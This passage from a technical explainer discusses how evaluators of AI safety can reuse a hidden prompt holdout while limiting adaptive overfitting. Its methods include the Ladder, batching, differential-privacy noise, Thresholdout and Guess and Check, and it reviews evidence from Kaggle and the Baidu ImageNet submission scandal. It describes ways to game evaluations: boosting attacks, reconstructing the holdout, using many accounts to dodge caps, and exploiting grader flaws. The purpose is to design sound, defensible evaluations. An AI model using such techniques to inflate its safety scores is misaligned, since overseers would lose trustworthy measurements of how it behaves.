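|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 points | 6.6 points | 3.4 points | 0.9 points |
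| 100 | 33 points | 7.0 points | 7.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 36 points | 7.5 points | 24 points | 5.9 points |
| 10,000 | 38 points | 8.0 points | 76 points | 19 points |

With 1,000 prompts, the Ladder's guarantee is useless for a safety evaluation. Its margin of error for 20 queries is larger than that of exact scores, which is already 27 points. With 100,000 prompts, the Ladder's margin becomes smaller than that of exact scores at around 100 queries, and by 10,000 queries it is also much smaller than that of ordinary pass-or-fail answers. But an error of 7 or 8 points is still too large to show that a model misbehaves less than 5 per cent of the time.

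An evaluator can reduce the error by displaying only "above 10 per cent" until a model scores lower than that. The displayed figure can then fall only from 10 per cent to zero, instead of from 100, so it can change far less often. For 1,000 queries on 100,000 prompts, the same proof gives an error of 3.8 percentage points instead of 7.5.

Blum and Hardt proved that no method can always keep the error below the order of √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance. The Ladder does not reach this limit, so better rules may exist. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) narrowed the gap with a randomised version of the Ladder whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4).

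### The Ladder on real submissions

Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no step size. The evaluator compares the new model with the best previous model on each prompt and updates the figure only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. If the two models disagree on 40 of 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.63 points, so the new model needs at least 7 fewer failures. The required improvement is smaller when the models are similar, because chance then affects both in nearly the same way. The guarantee above does not cover this version. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic, since it assumes that the model does not depend on the holdout and does not correct for repeated use.

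This version nevertheless withstood the boosting attack. Each time a random submission lowers the best score, the next one is less likely to beat it. As a result, only about log k of k random submissions produce an update, and the attacker has few useful answers to combine.

To measure how much the rule hurts honest contestants, Blum and Hardt replayed a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The 200 teams had made 1,830 submissions, of which 1,785 could be processed. Kaggle had used 3,600 test items for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final one. Blum and Hardt rescored the submissions under the version of the rule without a step size and recomputed both rankings. Among the top ten, two teams swapped places on the final leaderboard and three changed places on the public one. These differences were not statistically significant.

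The replay is good evidence that the Ladder would have ranked these submissions fairly. It provides little evidence on whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, because hardly any occurred in this contest. The contestants also saw Kaggle's ordinary scores while they worked, so the experiment could not show whether people build worse models when they receive less feedback.

Later experiments suggest that the threshold matters. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) attacked the Ladder on data from an Alzheimer's disease challenge. The Ladder reduced overfitting, but the best significance level was 0.15 in that experiment and 0.01 in another on scrambled data. A variant called LadderBoot was less sensitive to the choice. Every version also depends on knowing who is submitting, because the number of test items needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of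 accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

### Scoring models in batches

An evaluator who wants to return exact scores can limit how often the developer can react to them. If the developer submits 25 models together, sees all 25 scores and then prepares the next 25, a hundred models take only four rounds. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that k queries in r rounds can be answered with an error of order √(r log k / n), where n is the number of test examples, so the error grows much faster with the number of rounds than with the number of models.

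The simplest way to achieve this is to split the holdout between the rounds, so that the union bound covers all the models in each. If 1,000 prompts have to serve for 100 models, the margin that covers every score at once is:

| Rounds | Models per round | Prompts per round | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 6.4 points |
| 2 | 50 | 500 | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 25 | 250 | 12.9 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20.4 points |
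| 100 | 1 | 10 | 64.4 points |

Increasing the number of models tenfold, to 1,000 in four rounds, would raise the margin only from 12.9 to 14.6 points. Doubling the rounds to eight would raise it to 18.2. An evaluator can therefore allow large batches but should strictly limit how many there are.

This guarantee requires fresh prompts in each round, since the boosting attack needs only two rounds when exact scores come from the same prompts. Dwork and colleagues also give a method, EffectiveRounds, that works even when the boundaries between rounds are unknown. It answers queries from one part of the data until a noisy comparison with a separate part indicates overfitting, then switches to a fresh part. For 100 queries in four rounds with a margin of 10 points, its proof requires about 4.7 million items, whereas splitting the holdout by hand requires about 1,660.

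Batching slows honest developers down and gives them less flexibility. They have to wait for the round to close, and a mistake shared by all 25 models wastes a quarter of their opportunities. They also have to prepare alternatives before they know which approach works. This is easier when searching over settings than in a project where each idea builds on the last.

When the querier is a data analysis program, AdaptFun, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, can read its code and compute an upper limit on the number of rounds before the program runs. The tool draws a graph of the program's variables, connecting two of them if a change in one could alter the other, either directly or by changing which commands the program executes. It marks the variables that hold answers to queries and works out how often each command can run. The limit is the length of the longest chain of dependent queries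 that these counts allow. If a program asks k questions in a loop and then one last question based on all the answers, AdaptFun counts k + 1 queries but only two rounds.

The limit was exact or nearly exact on most of 25 test programs. Analysing one 502-line program, which made 326 queries in 12 rounds, took just over a second. AdaptFun sometimes counts too many rounds because it does not track which branch runs when. For instance, it counts about 2k rounds instead of k when a loop alternates between two branches. An evaluator who relies on such a count will be too cautious, which is safer than not being cautious enough. Three programs with complicated nested loops took too long to analyse, though a simpler version of the tool gave rougher limits for them in a fraction of a second.

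Knowing the number of rounds helps in choosing how to answer. Liu and colleagues ran the two-round program with different ways of protecting the data. With about 1,000 queries, splitting the data reduced the typical error from 0.050 to 0.028, and adding noise reduced it to 0.031. With about 10 queries, splitting increased the error, because there was little overfitting to prevent and each part had less data.

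When a team looks at the results before deciding what to try next, there is no such program to analyse, so the evaluator has to impose the rounds. It can do this by collecting submissions until a fixed date and returning all the scores together.

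## Add noise to the answers

An evaluator can also return a score after every query and add a small random amount to it. If a model misbehaves on 6.2 per cent of the holdout, the developer might see 5.4 or 7.1. The noise hides a change of 0.1 points, so the trick of reversing one answer and watching the score move no longer works. Noise also limits overfitting more generally. The theory behind this comes from research on how to publish statistics about a group without exposing any one person's record.

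### What differential privacy requires

Take two holdouts, S and S′, that are identical except for one prompt. A randomised method of answering, A, is *differentially private* with parameters γ and κ if, for every such pair and every set E of possible answers,

P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^γ × P(A(S′) ∈ E) + κ.

Most papers call these parameters ε and δ, but here those letters already stand for the margin of error and the chance of exceeding it. When γ is small, e^γ is about 1 + γ, so replacing one prompt can barely change the probability of any answer. κ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, which the strictest version sets to zero.

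The simplest private method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Noise of scale 1/(γn) makes an average over n items private with parameter γ and κ = 0. With 1,000 prompts, noise of scale 1 percentage point gives γ = 0.1. Replacing one prompt then makes any answer at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 times as likely as before.

### Why private answers prevent overfitting

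The argument compares the real holdout with one in which a single prompt is different.

1. The developer chooses the final model using only the evaluator's answers. Any calculation based on private answers is also private, so the choice of model is private too, whatever method the developer uses.
2. Pick one holdout prompt and imagine that the evaluator had drawn another in its place. The developer would have chosen each possible model with almost the same probability, to within a factor of e^γ.
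3. In the imagined case, the prompt had no influence on the model. The model would therefore be as likely to misbehave on it as on any new prompt.
4. In the real case, the chance of misbehaviour on that prompt can differ from this only by a factor of e^γ. The same holds for every prompt in the holdout, and so for the average score.

Suppose every model a developer might build has a true misbehaviour rate of 5 per cent, and γ is 0.1 for all the answers together. On average, the final model must then misbehave on at least 4.5 per cent of the holdout.

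A limit on the average error still allows occasional large errors. Dwork and colleagues, who first applied differential privacy to this problem, proved a stronger result that limits how often such errors occur. For a misbehaviour rate, it implies that if γ for all the answers together is at most ε, the chance that the final score is too favourable by ε or more is at most 3 exp(−ε²n). With 1,000 prompts and 95 per cent assurance, ε is 6.4 percentage points. The bound does not depend on the number of bits in the answers, so the evaluator can return a noisy score to any number of decimal places.

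### The privacy cost adds up

If an evaluator gives several private answers about the same holdout, their γ values add up, even when the querier chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The evaluator can therefore set a total and deduct each answer's γ from it. Repeated submissions of the same model have to count too, because a developer who submits it 100 times and averages the answers reduces the noise to a tenth.

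With 1,000 prompts and a total of 0.064, the evaluator could give one answer with noise of scale 1.6 points. Dividing the total among 20 answers would require noise of scale 31 points, which would make every answer useless.

A more careful calculation makes many answers cheaper. If each answer has parameter γ and κ = 0, then k answers together are private with parameters κ and

√(2k ln(1/κ)) × γ + kγ(e^γ − 1).

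The first term dominates when γ is small, and it grows only with the square root of k. With γ = 0.001 per answer and κ = 10⁻⁶, the total for 100 answers is 0.1 by simple addition and 0.053 by this formula. For 10,000 answers, the totals are 10 and 0.54.

The *Gaussian mechanism* uses noise from a normal distribution instead. Its variance is 1/(2n²ρ), where ρ is the privacy loss from one answer under a variant of differential privacy in which losses add, so k answers have a total loss of kρ. With 1,000 prompts, noise with a standard deviation of 2 points gives a loss of 0.00125 per answer. With 10,000 prompts, the same noise gives a hundredth of that loss, so the same total allows a hundred times as many answers. The number of queries that noise can support therefore grows with the square of the holdout's size.

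### Thresholdout charges only for overfitting

Many queries in an ordinary project cause no overfitting, and an evaluator can save most of the budget by not paying for them. Thresholdout, a method from the later paper by Dwork and colleagues on holdout reuse, does this with the help of a second set of items that the querier may use freely. In a safety evaluation, these could be published prompts of the same kind as the holdout. The evaluator chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, then works as follows:

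1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T and keep the result secret.
2. When a model arrives, stop if B has reached zero. Otherwise, measure the model's misbehaviour rate on the published prompts and on the holdout.
3. Add new Laplace noise of scale 4σ to the secret threshold, for this query only.
4. If the two rates differ by no more than this noisy threshold, return the rate on the published prompts.
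5. If they differ by more, return the holdout rate plus Laplace noise of scale σ. Then reduce B by one and draw new noise for the secret threshold.

Suppose T is 4 percentage points and a model misbehaves on 5.0 per cent of the published prompts and 5.8 per cent of the holdout. The evaluator will most likely return 5.0, so the developer learns only that the two rates are close. If the developer then trains on the published prompts until the rates are 1.0 and 6.5 per cent, the evaluator will probably return a noisy version of 6.5 and deduct one from B.

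Two variations suit safety evaluations. The evaluator can check only whether the model looks safer on the published prompts than on the holdout, so that a query counts against the limit only when it does. The evaluator can also replace the published prompts with any other source of estimates, such as the developer's forecast of the score.

For a margin ε, a permitted failure probability δ and at most k queries, the theorem sets T = 3ε/4 and σ = ε/(96 ln(4k/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is within ε of the true rate until B queries have overfitted, provided that n is at least of the order of

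(ln(k/δ)/ε²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(k/δ)/ε))}.

A query counts as overfitted here if the rate on the published prompts differs from the true rate by more than ε/2. The first factor is roughly the number of items needed to evaluate k models fixed in advance. The total number of queries can therefore be exponential in n, as long as the number that overfit stays well below n².

The constants in the proof are very large. For a margin of 10 points, 95 per cent assurance, 100 queries and B = 1, the proof requires about 1.4 million holdout items. Raising the number of queries to 10,000 increases this only to 2.1 million, but the requirement grows in proportion to B.

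Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with far less noise than the proof requires. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that appeared correlated with the label in both sets and combined up to 500 of them in a vote, much as in the boosting attack. With an ordinary holdout, the vote appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate on both sets, although no rule could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points.

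In a second test, 20 of the attributes really were weakly related to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the noise had not hidden the real pattern. These tests show that modest noise can stop one common kind of overfitting. A querier who tries to defeat the method might do more damage.

Noise hides the effect of single prompts on the score, but it does not stop anyone from exploiting the grader. A flaw in the grader, such as accepting every response that opens with an apology, can change the score by tens of points, which is too much for the noise to hide.

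### The limits: n queries and n squared

When an evaluator returns exact averages, a determined querier needs only about n queries to make the answers unreliable. Dwork and colleagues point out that one round of preparation is enough. The querier submits a batch of queries whose size is proportional to n, reconstructs nearly the whole holdout from the answers, and then designs one more query whose average on the holdout is far from the true average.

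Adding independent noise to each answer raises the limit to about n² queries. For k queries, Dwork and colleagues' proof requires a holdout of order √k (log k)^(3/2) / ε^(5/2), so doubling the holdout allows nearly four times as many queries at a given margin ε. They also describe a method that can answer exponentially many adaptive queries, but its computing time grows with the number of possible items, which is enormous for a test made of text prompts.

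*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved the first upper limit on the number of queries that efficient methods can answer, about n³. Its attack adapts a technique for tracing pirated films. If a company hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, it can trace a pirated version to one of the culprits, even if several customers mixed their copies to disguise the source. In the attack, the holdout items correspond to the culprits, and the evaluator's answers correspond to the pirated film.

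About n² queries reveal one holdout item. The querier then excludes that item from later queries and starts again, so recovering nearly all n items takes about n³ queries. After that, the evaluator has only a few unknown items left to base its answers on, and the querier can easily find a query that the evaluator answers wrongly. The querier also encrypts the queries so that the evaluator can read them only for items it holds. Otherwise, the evaluator could learn about the rest of the distribution from the queries.

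*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) reduced the limit to about n² queries. Its method is similar to how a company might trace leaks of a television series while the series is still running, cutting off each culprit as soon as it identifies one. The company can use the evidence it already has to find the other culprits. In the same way, the querier does not have to start again for each item.

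Both results assume that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as does most of modern cryptography. They also require a large variety of possible items, which text prompts easily provide. The querier in the proofs knows the true distribution, unlike the evaluator, and sends queries that no honest developer would send. The n² limit therefore applies to guarantees against every possible querier, and no efficient method with such a guarantee can do much better than differential privacy.

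### Rounding without noise

The n² guarantee relies on random noise. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that without randomness, the limit falls to about n log n queries if the querier has unlimited computing power. For every deterministic method, some querier has at least a 90 per cent chance of forcing an error of more than 10 points within that many queries. ChatGPT found the proof of the general case, and the team edited and verified it.

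The attack is easiest to follow against a grader whose answer depends only on how the submission performs on the holdout items. A grader that computes an average and rounds it is of this kind. The querier starts with a list of every holdout the evaluator might have, then shortens it as follows:

1. Put all N possible prompts in a row and imagine N + 1 models, where model j misbehaves on the first j prompts and on no others. If the grader is accurate, its answers must rise from about 0 per cent for the first model to about 100 per cent for the last.
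2. Neighbouring models differ on only one prompt. Only a holdout that contains this prompt can lead to a different answer.
3. The answers therefore cannot pass 50 per cent at the same point for nearly all the holdouts on the list. For at least one model, any accurate answer rules out a tenth or more of them.
4. Submit that model, remove the holdouts that do not fit the answer, and repeat.

The full proof separately handles any prompts that appear in most of the remaining holdouts. For 1,000 items drawn from 20,000 possible prompts, the querier needs at most about 94,000 queries, compared with a million for n². But they have to simulate the grader on as many as 20,000^1,000 holdouts, which no computer could do.

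Cohen and colleagues show that a deterministic method can still support about n² queries when queriers have realistic computing power. The method gets random bits from the holdout by dividing some of the items into blocks and recording which half of each block comes first alphabetically. A pseudorandom generator, a standard cryptographic tool, stretches these bits into as much noise as the method needs. An evaluator can therefore safely use noise from a good pseudorandom generator, as long as the starting value stays secret.

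A grader that rounds but adds no noise does not benefit from this result. If it rounds finely, the boosting attack inflates scores substantially after about n queries and needs little computation. If it rounds more coarsely, the transcript count still gives a guarantee for a number of queries proportional to n. Cohen and colleagues' result means no guarantee against every querier can cover many more queries than that. An evaluator who only rounds should therefore set the budget in proportion to n rather than n².

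### Noise compared with fresh prompts

The n² limit describes how the number of queries can grow with the size of the holdout, but it is little help in working out how many queries a particular holdout can support. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) tightened the known bounds for the Gaussian mechanism and compared them with data splitting, in which every query gets fresh items. Even the improved bounds beat data splitting only when both the holdout and the number of queries were large.

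Their bound for k answers, each with cost ρ, is

ε = √( (1/(2nδ)) × min over λ of (2ρkn − ln(1 − λ))/λ ) + (1/(2n)) × √( ln(4k/δ)/ρ ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the bound as small as possible. The first term covers overfitting and the second covers the noise itself. More noise means a smaller ρ, which reduces the first term and increases the second, so the evaluator chooses the ρ that minimises their sum.

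The table gives the number of items needed to keep every answer within 10 points of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence. The last column uses the transcript count for an evaluator who returns only "pass" or "fail". In that column, the guarantee covers the scores the evaluator computes but does not reveal.

| Queries | Fresh items for each query | Reused holdout with Gaussian noise | Reused holdout, pass or fail only |
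|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 4,800 | 185 |
| 20 | 6,700 | 15,700 | 880 |
| 70 | 27,800 | 27,900 | 2,610 |
| 100 | 41,500 | 33,000 | 3,650 |
| 1,000 | 530,000 | 104,000 | 34,800 |

Adding noise and splitting the items into a fresh set for each query both need about 28,000 items for about 70 queries. For 1,000 queries, noise needs a fifth as many items as splitting. Pass-or-fail answers need far fewer items than either method in every row after the first, but they give the developer much less guidance.

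Safety benchmarks often have only a few hundred items. With 400 items, an evaluator who wants this margin can report one model's exact score or give pass-or-fail answers for six models. The bound for Gaussian noise gives a margin of 35 points even for a single answer.

The proof is part of the problem. Even for a single query, which needs no noise, the bound requires 4,800 items instead of 185. It also worsens quickly as the evaluator demands more certainty, because δ is in the denominator of the first term rather than inside a logarithm. Rogers and colleagues note that later work improved the dependence on δ.

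However, better proofs may not help much against a hostile querier. Rogers and colleagues used 5,000 items to test an attack that combines the answers to many earlier queries into one final query. Even after 50,000 queries, the typical error it caused was within a factor of 2.5 of their theoretical upper bound. For Thresholdout, the gap between the upper bound and the error from the most damaging attack they found was much wider.

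### Guess and Check

Most queriers cause less overfitting than the worst case, so Rogers and colleagues propose a method that adjusts to the overfitting that actually occurs. In *Guess and Check*, the evaluator divides the items into a guess set and a holdout. For each query, the evaluator uses the guess set to produce an estimate and a margin of error, by any method they like, and then compares the estimate with the score on the holdout. If the two are close enough to justify the margin, the querier receives the estimate and learns nothing about the holdout except that the check passed. If not, the querier receives a rounded holdout score, and later checks become stricter.

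The guarantee comes from counting the possible transcripts, or sequences of results, as in SparseValidate. As long as every guess passes, only one transcript is possible, and the evaluator only has to allow for the growing number of queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, the evaluator can then check the hundredth guess to within 5 points using a holdout of about 2,800 items, with 95 per cent confidence across the whole series. If one earlier guess had failed and the evaluator had given its answer in steps of 5 points, the same check would need about 4,600 items. These figures exclude the guess set.

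Guess and Check resembles Thresholdout, but its guesses can come from a method that already resists overfitting, including Thresholdout itself, and the evaluator does not have to limit the number of failures in advance. If failures accumulate, the evaluator can give wider margins and continue, although the margins may eventually become too wide to be useful.

In experiments with up to 40,000 queries, Guess and Check answered roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best worst-case bound for Gaussian noise guarantees. With about 2,000 items or more, it outperformed the simple alternatives, including data splitting. In one run with 30,000 items, 4 of the 40,000 guesses failed, and the guaranteed margin was almost always within a factor of two of the largest actual error.

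The method also gives tighter margins for rates close to 0 or 100 per cent. When the true averages were 90 per cent, a check that used these tighter margins allowed almost a hundred times as many queries on the larger datasets. This matters for safety evaluations, where acceptable misbehaviour rates are usually low.

The simulated querier in these experiments was fairly mild. It asked difficult adaptive queries only at positions 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, or about 200 times in 40,000 queries. Rogers and colleagues tuned each method for this pattern. A developer who adapts every submission would probably cause more failures. The guarantee would still hold, but the budget would run out sooner or the margins would grow. A benchmark of a few hundred items is also well below the size at which the method began to help.

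### Correlated items and known distributions

The n² guarantee also assumes that the evaluator drew every item independently. If an evaluator writes ten versions of each of 100 requests, the 1,000 prompts are not independent, because a model that handles one version safely will often handle the other nine safely. A group of ten can move the score ten times as far as one prompt, so noise that hides the effect of one prompt may not hide the effect of the group.

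*Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) shows that when items are correlated, adding independent noise can support only about n queries, compared with n² for independent items. This holds even when the only queries allowed are those whose average on a new sample would almost certainly be close to the truth. Without that restriction, even a single query fixed in advance could be impossible to answer. In the paper's attack, the holdout consists of a few distinct items, each repeated many times, and each query targets one group of copies. A query limit based on the n² rate may therefore be too high for an evaluation with many paraphrases. It is safer to count each group of paraphrases as a single item when calculating n.

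An evaluator who knows a lot about where the items come from may be able to answer more than n² queries. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) assumes that both sides can draw samples from a known distribution and that no item is more than 1/λ times as likely in the real data as in that distribution. A test of a harmfulness filter would qualify, with λ equal to one half, if a known program generates the prompts and only their correct labels are unknown.

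Huh's method answers queries from a running approximation of the data. It checks each answer against the holdout, but corrects the approximation only when the error is too large. The number of corrections is capped, so a short transcript describes everything the querier could learn. This allows a proof based on counting transcripts instead of differential privacy. The computation is efficient, and the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

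The margin of error, ε, has a much larger effect on the number of items required. For a given level of assurance, the main term in that number is of the order of log(k/ε)/(λε⁴). With λ at one half and a margin of 10 points, 1/(λε⁴) is 20,000, before including the logarithm and any constant in the proof. Halving the margin multiplies that figure by sixteen.

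## What submission caps have achieved in competitions

The guarantees above protect an evaluator against the most damaging querier possible. If real queriers do much less harm, the evaluator can allow far more queries. Machine learning competitions provide the most evidence on this, because thousands of people have queried the same hidden items and the organisers often kept further items for a final score.

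### Public and final scores on Kaggle

The largest study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), compared public and private scores from 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly divides the test items into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit answers for every item without knowing which part it belongs to, and during the contest they see only their score on the public part. The private score decides the final ranking, and Kaggle reveals it after the contest ends. Contestants can't adapt to the private score before they see it, so a public score that is higher by more than chance would explain is a sign of overfitting.

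The study covers classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 34 of them the score was plain accuracy, and in all but one of those the public and private scores rose together and stayed close to equal. Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so the team also looked separately at the top tenth of submissions by public accuracy. These are the four accuracy contests with the most submissions:

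| Contest | Submissions | Public test items | Top tenth of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 or 696 | Public and private scores agree |
| Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | Public score about 1 point too high |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | Public score about 1 point too low |
| Cdiscount images | 5,859 | 530,455 | Public and private scores agree |

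The paper's text and appendix give different sizes for the voting contest's public test, so that result is hard to interpret. The speech contest is more informative. Contestants made nearly eight submissions per public item. A single querier with that many exact scores could have worked out many of the labels by changing one answer at a time, yet the leading entries did slightly better on private items than on public ones.

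A more sensitive test showed traces of overfitting. For each submission, the researchers calculated how often a random division of the test items would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Improbably large gaps were most common in the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which had no earlier scores to adapt to. Overfitting would produce this order. However, with 200,000 test items even a tiny gap is unlikely to arise by chance, and similar submissions tend to have similar gaps. Most of the gaps were below 1 point.

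In five of the 34 contests, the average public score was clearly higher than the private one. Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting. In one, the organisers had not divided the items at random. Another had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had very small tests: one had 90 public items, and the other two had 100 and 209 private items. With 209 items in each part, chance alone often separates the two scores by 4 points.

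These exceptions matter for safety evaluations, which often have test sets just as small. Roelofs and colleagues list the test sizes in their appendix. Excluding the voting contest, four of the seven contests with fewer than 1,000 public test items were exceptions, compared with one of the 24 contests with larger test sets. The team suggests at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

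Roelofs and colleagues also write that their findings call into question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable. Their data cannot settle that, because Kaggle normally caps daily submissions and the study has no uncapped contests for comparison. The private score may have limited overfitting as much as the caps did, since a contestant who overfits the public items gains nothing in the final ranking.

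Two papers draw different lessons from Kaggle. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) accepts the 2019 result and describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by it. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard, and plots contests in which public and private scores moved far apart. It chose some of these contests because they had the largest gaps on the platform, so they show that large gaps occur but give little evidence of how often.

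### New test sets for old benchmarks

Most research benchmarks have no private portion to check scores against. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had been tuning models on both benchmarks for almost a decade. The team went back to the original image sources, repeated the original selection and labelling as closely as it could, and ran existing models on the new images.

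| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New test images | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fall in accuracy across models | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Model with the best original score | 98.4%, then 95.5% | 82.9%, then 72.2% |
| Its rank on the new images | 1st | 3rd |
| Points gained on the new test per point gained on the old | 1.69 | 1.11 |

Every model scored lower on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. Chance accounts for only about 1 point of the fall. The rest could come from overfitting or from the new images being harder. To separate the two, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so if overfitting were heavy, their lead over older models should shrink on the new images. The last row of the table shows that it grew.

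The team also showed how easily the new images could have ended up harder than the originals. Crowd workers had judged whether each ImageNet candidate showed its assigned category. When the new test matched the original's rate of agreement among workers, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. It fell by 3.2 points when the team used only images that at least 70 per cent of workers had accepted, and rose by 2.1 points with the most widely accepted images. All three sets had correct labels, so a detail of the selection process changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

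This evidence does not rule out all overfitting. If adaptation had inflated every model's score by the same amount, their ranking would not have changed. A harder test also widens the gaps between models that scored close to 100 per cent on the old one, which could hide a modest amount of overfitting among the newest models. Ruling this out would require new images drawn from exactly the same source as the old ones, the kind of match that Kaggle's random division provides. Mania and colleagues report that a replication for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, also found no overfitting.

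### Why the overfitting was so mild

One explanation is that competing models resemble each other, as variants of a single model do, so chance affects their holdout scores in largely similar ways. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85 per cent of images, compared with 62 per cent if their errors had been independent. For models fixed in advance, accounting for this similarity raises the number that can be tested with the same guarantee about fourfold, from 257,397 to roughly a million. If one also assumes that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent, the number rises to 100 million.

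Even 100 million is small when the querier uses earlier scores to choose the next model. By the transcript count, two exact scores on 50,000 images have about 2.5 billion possible combinations, each of which could lead to a different next model. Models do remain similar under adaptation, and those from an automatic search for better network designs agreed on about 97.5 per cent of images in CIFAR-10. But the proven gain from similarity is too small to explain years of safe reuse by itself.

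Another explanation is the number of classes, or possible answers per item, which slows overfitting as described earlier. The full bound from Feldman and colleagues, which the attacks of Acharya and Suresh nearly reach, has two ranges. With k queries, n items and m classes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the best score that a querier with no prior knowledge can expect on the holdout is

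1/m + √(k/(mn)) when k is below n/m, and 1/m + k/n when k is above it.

The 1/m term is the accuracy expected from guessing, and the other term is the overfitting. Extra classes stop helping once there are more than n/k of them. With 1,000 questions and 100 queries, n/k is 10, so a test with fifty options per question is no better protected than one with ten. A filter that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless gets the least protection, because m is only 2.

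*Characterization of Overfitting in Robust Multiclass Classification* (Xu and Liu, 2023) extended the bound to robust accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the model also classifies every slightly altered version of it correctly. The upper limits stay the same, since a model's robust accuracy can never exceed its ordinary accuracy. The gain that Xu and Liu can guarantee an attacker is smaller, because it is multiplied by a factor of at most 1 that depends on where the items come from and shrinks as the test grows. Scoring by robust accuracy therefore does not make overfitting worse, but it does not justify a larger query budget either, since the factor may be close to 1 for some sources of items.

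The Kaggle results suggest that the number of classes is not the main reason. Forty of the 120 contests used AUC, a metric for two-class problems, and Roelofs and colleagues found much the same agreement between public and private scores in them. They had only overall scores for these contests, so they could not calculate how much of each gap was due to chance.

Perhaps people adapt very little to the answers they receive. Mania and colleagues cite Zrnic and Hardt, who proved better guarantees for queriers who cannot make full use of answers they received long ago. Feldman and colleagues add that effective attacks on tests with many classes take some sophistication, so a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to carry one out by accident. The speech contest fits this explanation, because its contestants had enough answers to do serious damage but did not.

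A contestant who tries can overfit the public leaderboard more than most do. In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, the team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, but it finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a sharp peak in the team's public results that was missing from its private ones. Most contestants adapted weakly because of how they chose to work, so an evaluator cannot count on weak adaptation from a querier who has a strong reason to work differently.

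The last explanation is that researchers ignore results that do not clearly beat the previous best, which in effect applies the Ladder even when the evaluator reports every score. Recht and colleagues mention this possibility, but say that their experiments give little reason to prefer it to the others. It is also hard to confirm from the theory, because the Ladder's guarantee allows errors of 6 to 8 points even with 100,000 items. The gaps on Kaggle were much smaller than that, and the guarantee does not explain why. Mania and colleagues expect that the full answer combines several of these effects.

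All this evidence supports a query budget well above the worst-case limits when the evaluator has many thousands of items and the queriers are honestly trying to improve their models. Two well-known cases show what happens when queriers have more to gain.

### Thirty accounts and a limit of two a week

The ImageNet test server allowed two submissions a week. On 2 June 2015, its organisers reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit allowed one account about 48 submissions in that period. The team made more than 40 submissions in five days in March.

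ImageNet (2015) explained that a team that tests many similar models can keep the one that scores best by chance, which gives "a small but potentially significant advantage". The team can also use the test results to choose what to work on next, when it should use only the training and validation data. The organisers declared Baidu's results not directly comparable with those of other groups, and asked Baidu not to submit for 12 months because new models might build on what its team had learned.

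The team apologised for exceeding the limit, but its leader, Ren Wu, also argued that the limit applied to each person. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, by dswalter, quotes the defence that the rule used the word "you" rather than "your team", and that the paper had five authors. On that reading, the team could have made about 240 submissions over the whole period, so its total of 200 might have been within the rules. The burst in March would still have broken them, because five people could make at most 20 submissions in five days, even if those days fell in two different weeks. The argument also does not explain why five authors needed 30 accounts.

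Baidu then conducted its own review and found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, which it called a breach of the rules. According to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*, the company dismissed Wu and announced staff training and a scientific advisory panel.

The cap had failed because the server counted submissions by account. The organisers noticed the irregularities only on 14 May, more than five months after the first of these submissions, but they could then reconstruct the activity from their records. A cap that explicitly applied to each team, and counted submissions across all its accounts, would have closed the loophole and removed the excuse.

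### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

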